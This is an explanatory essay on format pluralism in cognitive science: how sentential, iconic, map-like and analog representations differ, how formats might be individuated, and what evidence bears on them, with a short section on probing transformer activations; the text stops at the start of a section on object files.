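# Several representational formats in one mind, and how information moves between them

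## Content, vehicle and format

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a region. People make representations for one another when they write, draw or take photographs. Mainstream cognitive scientists think that minds also use inner representations, and many AI researchers think neural networks do too. The format of a representation is roughly the way it carries information. For example, a written description of a face and a photograph of the same face differ in format. Format pluralism is the view that one mind uses several formats, and format monism is the view that it uses only one. The two main questions are whether pluralism is true and, if so, how information passes between formats.

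A visitor to Harbour Street, an imaginary short street with a bakery, a school and a pharmacy, could describe it in a list of sentences, such as "The bakery is 100 metres from the north end" and "The school is opposite the bakery". She could photograph it from the north end. She could draw a map, with two parallel lines for the street and a labelled square for each building. Or she could cycle down it and stop at the pharmacy, using a mechanical odometer whose wheel turns as the bicycle moves. The angle of the wheel then stands for the distance she has covered.

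The content of each representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. All four concern Harbour Street, but their contents only partly overlap. The odometer's wheel represents a single distance. The photograph shows the colour of the bakery's awning, which the map leaves out.

The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as marks of ink, a pattern of pixels or the angle of a wheel. An object's physical properties belong to the vehicle only if they make a difference to whoever or whatever uses the object. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) gives the example of a paper map, where the printed shapes and colours belong to the vehicle but the type of paper does not. In an electronic computer, the vehicles are ranges of voltage that code for 1 and 0, and the exact voltage within a range does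 not matter. In a brain, they are most likely some aspect of neural activity, such as firing rates, and certainly not the colour or smell of the neurons.

The medium is the stuff vehicles are made of, including all the ways that stuff can vary, whether or not anyone uses the variation. If the visitor's pen leaks and she draws the pharmacy in thicker ink, the ink has varied in thickness, but readers of her map ignore this. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, draws the contrast in terms of dimensions of variation. The medium determines how many dimensions there are, and the format depends on which of them the operations on the medium are sensitive to. Switching from black ink to colour, for instance, can add dimensions to the medium without giving the map's readers any means of using them.

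Format is the way a vehicle's organisation carries its content, and it determines what a system can easily do with that content. Philosophers disagree about whether formats ultimately differ in their kind of content, some property of their vehicles, or the mapping between vehicle and content, but the practical side of the notion is fairly clear. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines two representations as informationally equivalent if a user can infer from each everything that is in the other. They are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A table of x and y coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a reader can see the peak of a curve at a glance on the graph but has to search for it in the table.

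A format makes a task easy only for a system that has the right processes for using it. Larkin and Simon mention that physics professors complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, and suggest that a diagram is largely useless to students who have not learned to make physical inferences from it.

### Four familiar formats

A representation in a sentential format, also called discursive, symbolic or language-like, consists of separate parts that combine by rules. Anyone who can write "the bakery is shut" and "the school is open" can therefore also write "the bakery is open". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* describes a similar condition on conceptual thought: a system that can represent *a* as F and *b* as G must also be able to represent *a* as G or *b* as F. Sentences also make it easy to generalise, to deny and to nest one claim in another,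 as in "If no shop on the street is open, the bakery is shut." Finding information is harder. Larkin and Simon point out that in a plain list without an index, a program has to go through the items one by one, and the items it needs for a single inference may be far apart. Their first example is a problem stated in words about three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. Everyone they had watched work on it drew a sketch.

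In an iconic format, parts of the representation stand for parts of what it represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a strong version of this for pictures, on which the parts of a picture are themselves pictures of parts of what the whole shows. Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, gives the example of a photograph of an origami cat, from which one could cut out the tail and have a picture of a tail. That patch of the photograph shows the tail's shape, colour and orientation together. Photographs therefore represent crowded scenes efficiently. A picture of Harbour Street on market day needs no more pixels than one of the empty street, while a description needs more words for every stall. But a picture cannot easily represent one property without representing others. A photograph can hardly show that an awning is red without also showing roughly how big it is, and no photograph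 of the street shows that the bakery never opens on Mondays. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani remark that a photo is better than a verbal description for recognising Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in a crowd, but that a description is better for drawing attention to some less noticeable feature of her face.

A map-like format uses markers, placed so that relations among the markers mirror relations among the things marked. The markers need not look like anything. Clarke's example is a seating plan in which the students' names stand where the students sit. Maps are easy to revise. If the pharmacy moves to the north end of Harbour Street, the visitor moves one square, and that single change corrects the pharmacy's distance from the bakery, its distance from the school and the order of the buildings. On a street with twenty buildings, a list that spelled out these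 relations would need up to nineteen corrections when one building moved. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, an essay on ordinary physical maps, Camp (2018) emphasises that someone correcting a list of sentences can stop halfway and leave it inconsistent. It is impossible to draw a single map that is inconsistent in this way.

The trade-off is that maps can express only a limited range of claims. In Camp's example, a map can show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun only by putting that person at a more or less specific place, and it has no direct way to show that *everyone* in a red shirt is carrying one. Maps also cannot readily nest claims to any depth, as a sentence does in "everyone who lives opposite a shop knows someone who works in it". A cartographer can use stripes to mean "either this or that", but on Camp's view this comes entirely from the meaning the cartographer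 gives the stripes, not from how the marks combine. Even empty space can be ambiguous. A blank spot on a published street plan usually means that there is no pharmacy there, but a sketch of the way to a party that shows one petrol station beside a crucial turning does not imply that the route has no others.

In an analog format, a quantity in the vehicle rises or falls with the quantity it represents. The odometer's wheel is analog because it turns further as the bicycle goes further. Many odometers have a row of digits instead. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, illustrates the difference with thermometers. A column of liquid 74 centimetres high is taller than one of 73 centimetres, whereas the string "74" is merely a different string from "73". On his account, an analog vehicle need not change smoothly, so a clock whose hand moves in ticks is still analog. Analog quantities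 are easy to compare, since the larger quantity has the larger vehicle. Mallory notes that noise also does little damage where slight differences between vehicles make only slight differences in content. A wheel that slips slightly gives a distance that is wrong by a few centimetres, while one smudged digit can turn 140 metres into 740. But a wheel is poorly suited to representing anything except its one magnitude. It cannot present the distance as "not 300 metres" or "either 200 or 400", and a reader who wants an exact figure has to measure the angle.

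Ordinary representations often fit more than one of these categories. A street map, for example, usually has names written on it. Maley counts both photographs and maps as analog representations. In a black-and-white photograph, for example, the grey of each point varies with the brightness of the corresponding point in the scene.

### From paper to minds

All four formats are familiar from things people make, but it takes evidence to show that anything inside a head has one of them. Female baboons, for example, live in troops with ranked families and a further ranking within each family. They act according to these ranks, and they seem surprised when experimenters play them calls from an encounter in which a lower-ranking female challenges a higher-ranking one. The content is reasonably clear (who outranks whom), and the vehicles are presumably patterns of neural activity, but the format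 in which those patterns represent the ranking is still an open question. As Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani recount, Camp suggested in earlier work that it might be something like a family tree. Moving one individual in a tree changes her relations to all the others at once, whereas a set of sentence-like records would need rewriting pair by pair. The proposal also fits the limits of what baboons can do, since an animal with a language-like system should show more of that system's power in other tasks.

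The comparison with public representations has several limits, which Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani list in a later paper, *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*. A mark on a town plan means a church because of the mapmaker's intentions and a convention that readers know. Neither can explain how a pattern of neural firing comes to have content, since inner representations are supposed to underlie intentions and conventions. The parts of a brain that respond to such a pattern also do not interpret it as a reader interprets a map. Sprevak and Fallon give a similar warning about modern AI systems in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI. Calling an inner state "sentential" or "map-like" is therefore best taken as a first description, which closer study of the processes that use the state may correct.

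### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, arranged in successive layers. Numbers called weights control these steps, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each piece of the input. Weights and activation vectors could both carry content, but Mallory advises distinguishing them because the weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activation vectors change with each input.

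Most large language models are networks of a type called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, often of several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector that it received:

x₍ₗ₊₁₎ = x₍ₗ₎ + u₍ₗ₎

Here x₍ₗ₎ is the vector for one token when it reaches layer *l*, and u₍ₗ₎ is that layer's update, which depends on x₍ₗ₎ and, through an operation called attention, on the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so information from any layer can reach all later ones. The layers also share one medium, vectors of a fixed length, but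 this does not determine the format of the information, just as ink on paper can hold either a list of sentences or a map.

Mechanistic interpretability is the young field that investigates the inner workings of such models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) bring together many of its findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. One of the field's basic ideas is the feature direction. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and the proposal is that the network encodes a property, such as whether a shop is open, along one direction in that space. To measure how far a vector points along a direction of length 1, one multiplies the two entry by entry and adds the results. For example, if the direction for "open" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation vector is (3, 1), the result is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If positive values stand for "open" and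 negative ones for "shut", the network has encoded the shop as open. Some proposed encodings use more than one direction. For instance, role-filler representations encode which item occupies which position in a structure, and manifolds are curves or surfaces along which a variable such as a date varies.

The word "feature" has caused some confusion because researchers use it both for a property in the world, such as a curve in an image, and for the direction or neuron that responds to that property. The forum post *What the hell is a representation anyway* traces this confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. In this example, the direction or neuron belongs to the vehicle, and the curve is the content.

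Researchers commonly look for such a direction with a probe, a simple model trained to predict one property from activation vectors. They might collect a few thousand short texts about shops, half about open shops and half about closed ones, and record each text's activation vector x at a chosen layer. They would then fit a direction *w* and a number *b* so that w·x + b is positive for the open shops and negative for the closed ones, and test the probe on texts not used in the fitting. Success shows that the vectors contain information about the property in a form that a simple model can extract. It does not show that the network uses the information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with openness, such as the mention of a weekday. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that trained networks may represent simple, linear features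 more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so a property's weak representation in the vectors is poor evidence that it matters little to the computation.

To test for use directly, a researcher changes the activation vector while the network is running and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the two-number example, subtracting 5.2 times the direction from (3, 1) gives (−0.12, −3.16), whose value along the direction is −2.6, so the shop should now count as shut. If the text ends "so the bakery is", the model should shift its probability from "open" towards "closed". It should also change its answer to other questions that depend on the same fact, such as whether a customer can buy bread there now. Another common method replaces the whole vector with one recorded while the model processed a different text. Both methods need a comparison, such as an equally large change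 in a random direction, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output somehow. Too large a change can also produce a vector unlike any that the network forms on its own, in which case the researcher learns little about how the network normally works.

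## What makes two representations differ in format

Whether a mind uses one format or several depends on when two representations count as having the same format. Besides the three criteria already mentioned (content, vehicle and the mapping between them), a recent proposal distinguishes formats by the computations that the vehicles allow. The baboons' hierarchy is a useful test of all four criteria, because a family tree and a set of sentence-like records could contain exactly the same facts about who outranks whom.

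### The baboon hierarchy in numbers

Suppose that a troop has 20 adult females and that no two share a rank. One way to store the ranking is as a separate statement for each pair, such as "Ada outranks Bea", which takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 statements. If the lowest female rises to the top, the 19 statements about her must change. A ranked list stores the same information as a sequence of 20 names, and moving her name from the bottom to the top makes the same update in one step.

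The number of changes this move requires depends on how the list is stored. If each name is stored with its rank, the promoted female becomes number 1 and the others each drop a place, so 20 numbers change. Programmers often give each entry a pointer to the next one instead, a method that Waszek (2023) explains with a queue of emails in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*. In such a list, the promotion changes only three pointers: the one that marks the top of the list, the one from the promoted female to the former leader, and the one that used to lead to her from the female above. The list is worse than the statements at some other tasks. To check whether the fourteenth female outranks the seventeenth, a process has to go down the list until it reaches one of them, whereas with a good index to the statements it could look up the answer in one step.

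Camp's tree has families on one level and their members on the level below. If the 20 females form five families of four and the lowest family rises above the rest, each of its members changes her relation to 16 others. Updating the hierarchy then means rewriting 64 pairwise statements, but moving only one branch of the tree. Cheney and Seyfarth (2007), in *Baboon Metaphysics*, describe groups of up to 150 animals with eight or nine families of females, and a hierarchy of just 60 females would need 1,770 statements. They took the baboons' skill with such hierarchies as a sign of language-like representations, a conclusion that Camp rejects.

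Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, argues that the all-at-once updating Camp finds in maps only reflects the trivial fact that distances are relations. Enlarging the circle that stands for London's population on a map does not change Berlin's circle. The same limit applies to the baboons' tree, since moving a female in it would not correct a record of her age. But relational content alone cannot explain why updating the list takes fewer changes, because the 190 statements are about the same relations and still need 19 changes.

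### Contents, vehicles and the mapping between them

On the content criterion, representations differ in format if they represent different kinds of thing. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani give two examples in their survey of theories. The philosopher John Haugeland held that discursive representations have contents that stand by themselves, while iconic ones have contents that are essentially related to other contents. He also included distributed representations, whose contents are associated by similarity or by patterns of stimulus and response. For Christopher Peacocke, a representation is analog if it represents a magnitude.

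On Haugeland's scheme, the baboons' representation would seem to be iconic whatever vehicles carry it, because a rank is a relation to other ranks. But then the tree and the 190 statements have the same format, since both represent who outranks whom. A defender could answer that their contents differ, because "Ada outranks Bea" has its meaning independently of the other statements, while the meaning of a position in a tree depends on the other positions. The difference in format would then depend mostly on how the vehicles are organised. Peacocke's criterion, at least in this bare form, cannot distinguish a mercury thermometer from a digital one, since both represent a temperature.

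The more common approach is to look at the vehicles, and Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite the philosopher Jacob Beck as an example. On this approach, a format is discrete if its vehicles come in separate types, as digits do, and analog if they vary continuously, like the mercury. This does not help much with the baboons. Any one female can change places independently of the rest, which suggests discrete vehicles, but the statements, the list and the tree all have discrete parts, so the test does not distinguish them. Kozak adds that being analog is neither necessary nor sufficient for being iconic. A digital photograph is still a picture, and, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed, analog and digital machinery can carry out the same calculation.

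Andrew Lee, Joshua Myers and Gabriel Rabin propose that formats differ in the function from vehicles to contents, so the difference need not lie in the vehicles alone or the contents alone. Under one such function, which Beck discussed in an earlier paper, relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things represented. The baboon formats do differ in this way. A name's place in the ranked list mirrors the female's place in the troop, whereas shuffling the 190 statements would not change what they mean.

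The mapping criterion has to specify which relations among vehicles matter, because any set of vehicles stands in many relations and some may mirror the world by accident. Suppose a baboon's brain happens to store its statements in order of rank, but every process that uses them reads each statement separately. The order then mirrors the hierarchy but makes no difference to what the baboon does. The natural way to exclude such cases is to count only the relations that the rest of the system responds to.

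### Computational profiles

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define a format as the computational profile of a system of representations, which consists of inner and outer constraints. Inner constraints are the limits on the values that a vehicle can take, including how many separate ways it can vary. Outer constraints are the limits that vehicles put on one another's values. They compare this with toy action figures. Some figures have an arm that can stop at any angle, while others have one that clicks between a few positions, which is a difference in inner constraints. On some figures, moving one leg also moves the other, which is an outer constraint.

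Only variation that matters to the computation counts, so a voltage in a digital computer is treated as having just two possible values. Mallory uses much the same idea to separate format from medium.

In the troop of 20, each of the 190 statements has two possible values, depending on which female of the pair ranks higher. If nothing else constrains them, the statements together have 2¹⁹⁰ possible states, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. Only 20! of these, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, are consistent rankings. Every other state contains a circle, such as Ada outranking Bea, Bea outranking Cleo and Cleo outranking Ada. The ranked list can only be in one of the 20! consistent states, because each place holds one name. The list therefore has strong outer constraints that the statements lack, so by this criterion the two differ in format even though they can represent exactly the same rankings.

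Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's main example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. A rat on Harbour Street might have one cell that fires at the bakery, another at the school opposite and a third at the pharmacy further along. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, whether or not the animal is moving around, so activity in the bakery cell makes activity in the school cell more likely. This happens even though the cells are not laid out in the brain the way the buildings are laid out on the street.

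To find the format, one describes only how the cells' activity varies, ignoring what the cells are about. The vehicles are the cells, and the inner constraints are the distinct levels of firing that later stages treat differently. Experiments have to determine how many levels there are. The outer constraints are probabilities relating the firing of different cells. If the bakery cell is firing at a high rate, the school cell will fire at a medium or high rate with a certain probability, while the pharmacy cell may be hardly affected. On Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view, the format is a partially connected stochastic array.

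That description isn't specific to space, so the same format should suit other tasks that involve points and distances. There is some evidence that the system handles such tasks, including ones about "distances" between concepts. They conclude that calling it a cognitive map is misleading, because the cells are not laid out like the places, their activity is partly random, and the name wrongly suggests that the system is only about space. The point about layout is the weakest, because the usual loose definition of a map-like format requires relations among markers to mirror relations among things, and the tendency of cells to activate each other could be such a relation.

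### Can behaviour reveal a format?

In Larkin and Simon's terms, the ranked list and a consistent set of 190 statements are informationally but not computationally equivalent. They quantified such a difference with a pulley problem, which asks how heavy one weight must be to balance another. When they solved it using a list of formal sentences and a simple rule for moving attention along the list, the seven inferences required examining items 138 times. This was partly because one rule applies only if a weight hangs from a single rope, and confirming that there is no second rope means checking the whole list. When the same facts were indexed by location, as in a diagram, attention only ever had to move to one of at most two neighbouring places. Both versions used the same physics and gave the same answer, a ratio of five to one.

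For Larkin and Simon, a representation includes both the stored data and the processes that work on it. This makes it hard to discover inner formats from behaviour. Larkin and Simon mention the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1978 that there is no operational way to tell an inner propositional representation from a diagrammatic one.

The core of this argument is that a suitable change in the processes can hide a change of format. Suppose a theory holds that a baboon hears a call s, encodes it in a ranked list by a process E, updates the list by a process T and produces a reaction by a process D. The reaction is then D(T(E(s))). Let f be a translation that turns each ranked list into the matching set of statements, and f⁻¹ the reverse translation. A rival theory can now use statements throughout, with these processes:

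E* = f∘E, T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, D* = D∘f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means that the process on its right happens first. Composing the three processes cancels each f with an f⁻¹, so D*(T*(E*(s))) = D(T(E(s))). The rival theory therefore predicts the same reaction to every call, provided that the translation loses no information and a brain could carry out the adjusted processes.

Waszek explains Simon's ideas with an example that also shows how natural such an arrangement can be. A university keeps its student files in a basement, ordered by student number. New managers want to request files by name instead. The archivists do not want to move tens of thousands of files, so they write an alphabetical index that gives the number for each name. The managers upstairs get each file within minutes and cannot tell whether anyone has reordered the shelves.

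Scientific American reported playback experiments in which baboons paid more attention to apparent reversals of rank between families than to those within a family. This is good evidence that baboons represent families as well as individuals, but it doesn't establish the format of those representations. A store of statements could include "Ada belongs to the top family", and a process could give more weight to statements of that kind.

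One reply is to measure how long things take. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether one object could be rotated into the other. When it could, the average response time increased linearly with the angle of rotation, as if people were turning a mental image at a constant speed. The same method could in principle work on the baboons. If they store separate statements and change them one at a time, they should take longer to register a promotion by 19 places than a promotion by one, whereas a pointer-based list should make no such difference.

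Timing rules out many combinations of format and process, but it does not determine the format. A brain that changed 19 statements in parallel might register the large promotion as fast as the small one. And a theory in which people store a description such as "tilted by 60 degrees" can also predict Shepard and Metzler's result, if the description changes by one degree at a time. The one-degree steps are an extra assumption, though, because a process could rewrite the description from 60 to 0 in a single step. A picture-like format explains the intermediate positions more easily, although a picture's pixels could in principle also change all at once.

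Simon went further in 1978 and proposed defining a representation by the operations that are fast on it, so that timing experiments could settle the question completely. Waszek argues that Simon's account then amounts to only a list of fast operations. If so, saying that someone uses mental images means only that certain operations are quick for them, and it is no longer clear what we learn from this about how the brain organises its information. The archivists' index would likewise count as an alphabetical filing system, which is good enough for the managers but misdescribes how the files are arranged in the basement.

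Another reply is that a compensating process uses extra time and energy. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani therefore expect natural selection to have favoured formats that come fairly close to the best one for a task. Researchers can look for the best computational solution to a problem and then check whether the animal seems to use it. On this view, the ranked list or the tree is more likely than 190 statements, but not certain, since Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept that selection does not usually reach the optimum. Evolution has to start from what is already there, just as the archivists' arrangement took less work because of how the files were already stored.

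Camp's argument from baboons' limited abilities is open to a similar response. A language-like format could be tied to a narrow set of processes that use it only for rank. The argument still has some force, because it would be odd for such a flexible format to have such a limited use.

The most direct reply is to look inside the brain. Recordings of place cells can show which cells activate each other, and anyone who posits an extra translation step then has to identify where in the brain it happens. *Perceiving Events and the Format of Time* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a case where such evidence seems to exclude all the familiar formats. It presents evidence that the brain tracks durations of roughly 30 to 500 milliseconds through a changing subset of active neurons. No quantity builds up as time passes, so the representation is not analog. The same activity carries both the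 length of a sound and its pitch, so the representation lacks the separate parts for an event and its properties that a sentence would have.

Neural evidence also needs interpreting, because an experimenter may find that a population of cells carries information about duration without knowing which features of the activity other parts of the brain respond to. Anderson's argument is much weaker once researchers can observe or alter the steps between input and reaction, but they have to establish those steps one by one. The case for the baboons' tree does not yet rest on such evidence.

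### The risk of too many formats

One worry about the computational criterion is that it produces too many formats. Two groups of place cells with slightly different connections have slightly different profiles and so, strictly, different formats. Some of the relevant properties also come in degrees, which makes it hard to say where one format ends and another begins. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss density, which concerns whether there is always another possible vehicle between any two, and repleteness, the range of variations in a vehicle that matter to the computation. If hardly any two systems share a format, the notion is no longer useful for generalising about them.

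An example from Larkin and Simon suggests that the worry also applies to ordinary cases. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. For this reader the two versions of a Russian text are computationally different, yet both are sentences, and few people would call them different formats.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reply that a format is a cluster of profiles similar enough to treat as the same without losing anything in the explanation. The clusters have fuzzy edges, like many categories in biology, and how finely one divides them depends on what one wants to explain. A researcher comparing two kinds of place-cell system might need to separate formats that someone comparing memory with vision would group together. In their later paper, they say that if no useful clusters turned up, we should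 give up the notion of format.

The reply is reasonable, but if the number of formats depends on the question, then "How many formats does the mind use?" has no single answer. Defenders of views such as perceptual pluralism, on which perception uses several formats, then have to specify how finely they are counting. *Perceiving Events and the Format of Time* suggests classifying formats instead by how a system can extract or decode the information. This also avoids comparisons with sentences and pictures, though it too would need a standard for which differences in decoding are large enough to matter.

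Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think that the comparison with public representations is partly to blame for the short lists of formats that most theorists use. People communicate mainly with sentences, pictures and maps, so researchers tend to look for inner versions of these. One of their examples is the ability to keep track of four or five moving objects on a screen among similar ones, even while the objects change colour and shape. Some researchers have inferred that the visual system attaches to each object something like the word "this", which picks it out without describing it. In unpublished work, Andrew Rubner and Vernazzani explain the ability without any such element. They propose that an object at one moment can look like the same object at the next only if the two sets of properties by which vision tracks it, F₁ and F₂, have a member in common:

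F₁ ∩ F₂ ≠ ∅

A red rectangle that turns into a green triangle as it crosses the screen still follows a continuous path, and that is enough overlap. But the principle as stated gives only a necessary condition. Two white circles on the same screen also share a colour, so a full explanation has to specify which shared properties are enough and when.

Even if that explanation fails, the example supports a modest version of their warning. Comparing vision to the word "this" can lead researchers to ask what kind of demonstrative vision uses before anyone has shown that it uses one. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani do not want to ban such comparisons, and they treat Camp's tree as a rough model that further evidence can correct. The tree gives researchers something definite to look for, such as a group of neurons in which promoting one female changes the activity that represents her relations to all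 the others.

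## One format or many: positions and arguments

Most participants in the debate about how many formats a mind uses divide them coarsely into sentence-like and picture-like representations. Psychologists often call formats "codes". Even on this division, theorists have argued for one code, two, three or an open-ended number.

### From one code to an open-ended number

In 1973 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique of the idea that people think with inner pictures. He argued that someone who imagines Harbour Street consults a structured description of it, in the same language-like code as the rest of her knowledge. This code is amodal, meaning it belongs to no particular sense. In 2002 the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued for almost the reverse, that concepts consist of representations that originate in the senses. On his view, someone who thinks about the bakery reuses the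 representations with which she sees or smells it. Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, groups the two together because both hold that perception and thought always share a code. But Prinz's view may be monist only in that respect, because if vision and smell have different formats, thoughts that draw on both senses will have more than one.

Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, which he set out at length in 1986, has a verbal code for words and a non-verbal code for images. Paivio used it to explain why people remember concrete words such as "bicycle" better than abstract ones such as "justice". He argued that people can store a concrete word in both codes, which gives them two chances of recalling it. John Anderson had doubts about identifying formats from behaviour, but ACT*, his 1983 theory of the mind's overall organisation, has three codes: strings that preserve the order of items,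 images that preserve their layout, and propositions that preserve meaning.

Other theorists assign different formats to different parts of the mind. Fred Dretske, Susan Carey, Tyler Burge and Ned Block have held that perception is iconic and thought is discursive, and they use this difference to say where perception ends and thinking begins. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reject short lists of formats and hold that only research on brains and other systems can show how many there are.

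*The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022), the main recent defence of language-like thought, isn't monist either. It characterises a language of thought by six properties. Such a language has separate parts, which keep their identity whatever role they fill, so "Ada" is the same symbol whether Ada outranks someone or is outranked. It also combines predicates with the things they apply to, has logical operators such as "not" and "if", feeds many kinds of inference, and can have abstract content. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that these properties occur together in object perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in adults' automatic judgements. But they grant that the mind may also contain iconic and associative structures, and even something like deep neural networks. Their dispute with most pluralists is therefore about how much of cognition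 uses the language-like format.

### Four claims under one name

"Format pluralism" can mean at least four things, which the visitor to Harbour Street can illustrate:

- Different systems in her mind use different formats. Her vision represents the street in something like a picture, and her reasoning uses something like sentences.
- One system uses several formats. Her vision by itself produces both a picture-like representation of the scene and a sentence-like record of the bakery.
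- She stores the same information twice, for instance the bakery's distance from the north end both as a position on an inner map and as the number 100.
- One representation mixes formats, as a map with written names on it does.

A theorist can accept one of these claims and reject others. Block, for example, thinks that perception is iconic, while visual working memory, which keeps a few items available for some seconds, is largely discursive. He assigns different formats to different systems but denies that perception itself uses several. A mind could also have several formats without storing anything twice, since each format might hold facts that the others lack.

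Hybrid representations, such as labelled maps, need the most explanation. Quilty-Dunn compares formats to languages, whose parts do not normally combine with parts of other languages. A cartographer can set up a convention that a name belongs to the square beside it, but a theory of mental hybrids has to explain what links their parts in the mind. It is also unclear how many formats a hybrid contains. If the names and squares obey one set of rules, a system of labelled maps has a single computational profile, and so counts as one format on Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's criterion. A mind that used only labelled maps would be monist by that criterion and pluralist by the everyday one.

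### The argument from task fit

The most general argument for pluralism is about cost. It has three premises:

1. Minds perform tasks that call for different operations.
2. No single format makes all of these operations cheap.
3. Minds nevertheless perform all of these tasks quickly.

The conclusion is that minds probably use more than one format.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's discussion of episodic memory, which is memory for events one has experienced, supports the first premise. Someone recalling her tenth birthday party needs the gist (there were other children, it was in the afternoon) and sometimes a detail such as the shape of the cake. Research suggests that the front of the hippocampus stores the gist, while the rear and the neocortex store the details. A compact format suits the gist because it takes less space and perhaps less energy to reactivate, but it has too few possible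 vehicles to distinguish fine shades of icing. Recall would then expand the gist into a richer format and fill the gaps from general knowledge of parties. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani offer this only as a plausible story because researchers still know little about the computations the brain uses in recall.

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a system stores a view of Harbour Street as a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, with 24 bits for the colour of each. In a picture-like array, a point's place in the array gives its location, so the whole view takes 24 million bits. A set of separate statements, such as "the point at 407, 212 is red", must also specify each location, which takes another 20 bits per point and brings the total to 44 million. The system could omit the locations by always keeping the statements in the same order, but they would then form an array. Pictures,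 however, are poor at expressing negations and generalisations, no matter how many pixels they have.

A monist can reply that one code is enough if the mind has specialised processes. Prinz's side, for instance, could treat denial as a process, such as comparing a perceptual representation with the scene and registering a mismatch. A language-like store can also answer spatial questions quickly if it is indexed by location, as Larkin and Simon's pulley problem showed. But the index is a stored representation that the system has to build and update. If other processes depend on how the index is organised, it may well count as a second format on the computational criterion, in which case the monist can claim a single code only by using a coarser criterion.

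A brain could also do without an index by checking all its statements at once. This would be fast but would take more neurons and energy. The third premise therefore has to be about resources as well as speed, which makes it harder to establish. The premise also applies only to tasks that minds are good at. Most people are slow at multiplying four-digit numbers in their heads, and a monist could say that this slowness shows the limits of the one format they have. So a pluralist needs at least two tasks that people perform efficiently, with no single format suited to them all.

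Pluralism also has the problem of translating between formats. Quilty-Dunn points out that if perception and thought share a format, thought can use perceptual information immediately. This would help explain how easily people update their beliefs and plan actions based on what they see. Four formats could need up to 12 one-way translations (4 × 3), and Pylyshyn argued that even two codes would need a third to connect them.

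Whether translation is worth its cost depends on how much work comes after it. Suppose that each step of a task costs *a* in the present format and *b* in a better one, and that translating costs *t*. For a task of *k* steps, translation pays off if

t + kb < ka, or equivalently k > t / (a − b)

If each step takes 20 units of processing in one format and 2 in the other, and translation takes 90, translating reduces the total for tasks of six steps or more. The objection is therefore strongest for short, urgent tasks, such as stepping back from a car, and weakest for long ones, such as working out a pulley problem. Storing information in both formats from the start avoids having to translate it when it is needed, but the system then has to keep the two copies consistent.

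### Evidence for icons in vision

The task-fit argument does not establish which formats a mind uses or where. Quilty-Dunn argues from experiments that vision produces both icons and discursive representations. The experiments rely on the difference between icons, whose parts each represent several properties at once, and discursive representations, which have separate parts for separate individuals and properties.

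In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people displays of, for example, nine letters arranged in rows. They could name only three or four. But when a cue picked out one row after the letters had disappeared, they could name nearly all the letters in that row. They had not known which row would be cued, so they must have briefly retained nearly the whole display. An icon would explain this capacity, because a picture can include more letters without needing more vehicles. In 2014 Bronfman and colleagues found that people also registered the colours of the rows, with no apparent loss in memory for the letters, although they had to encode the letters of only one row.

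Mental images seem to share this structure. Finke and Pinker (1982) showed people a picture of four dots, replaced it with an arrow, and asked whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Responses took longer the further the arrow was from the dot, as if people were scanning across the space between them. Pylyshyn defended a purely discursive account of such results. As with mental rotation, timing alone cannot rule out such an account.

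People can also judge the average of a group without retaining its members. Ariely (2001) showed participants up to 16 circles of different sizes and then a single circle, and asked whether it had been in the set. Participants tended to say yes if its diameter was close to the average, whether or not it had been there. They were also better than chance at telling whether a circle was larger or smaller than the average. Quilty-Dunn infers that vision computes the average from an icon, without a separate symbol for each circle. Someone who thinks vision makes 16 separate records, averages them and discards them would have to explain how, since people can individuate only about four objects at once. In another study, people with prosopagnosia, who have great difficulty recognising faces, judged the average identity of a crowd of 18 faces about as well as other people did.

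### Object files

The evidence for discursive representations comes from how people keep track of objects. In the standard tracking experiment, which Pylyshyn and Storm introduced in 1988, about eight objects appear on a screen and around four flash to mark them as targets. All the objects then move, and participants follow three or four targets well, even when the objects look identical and cross paths or pass behind barriers.

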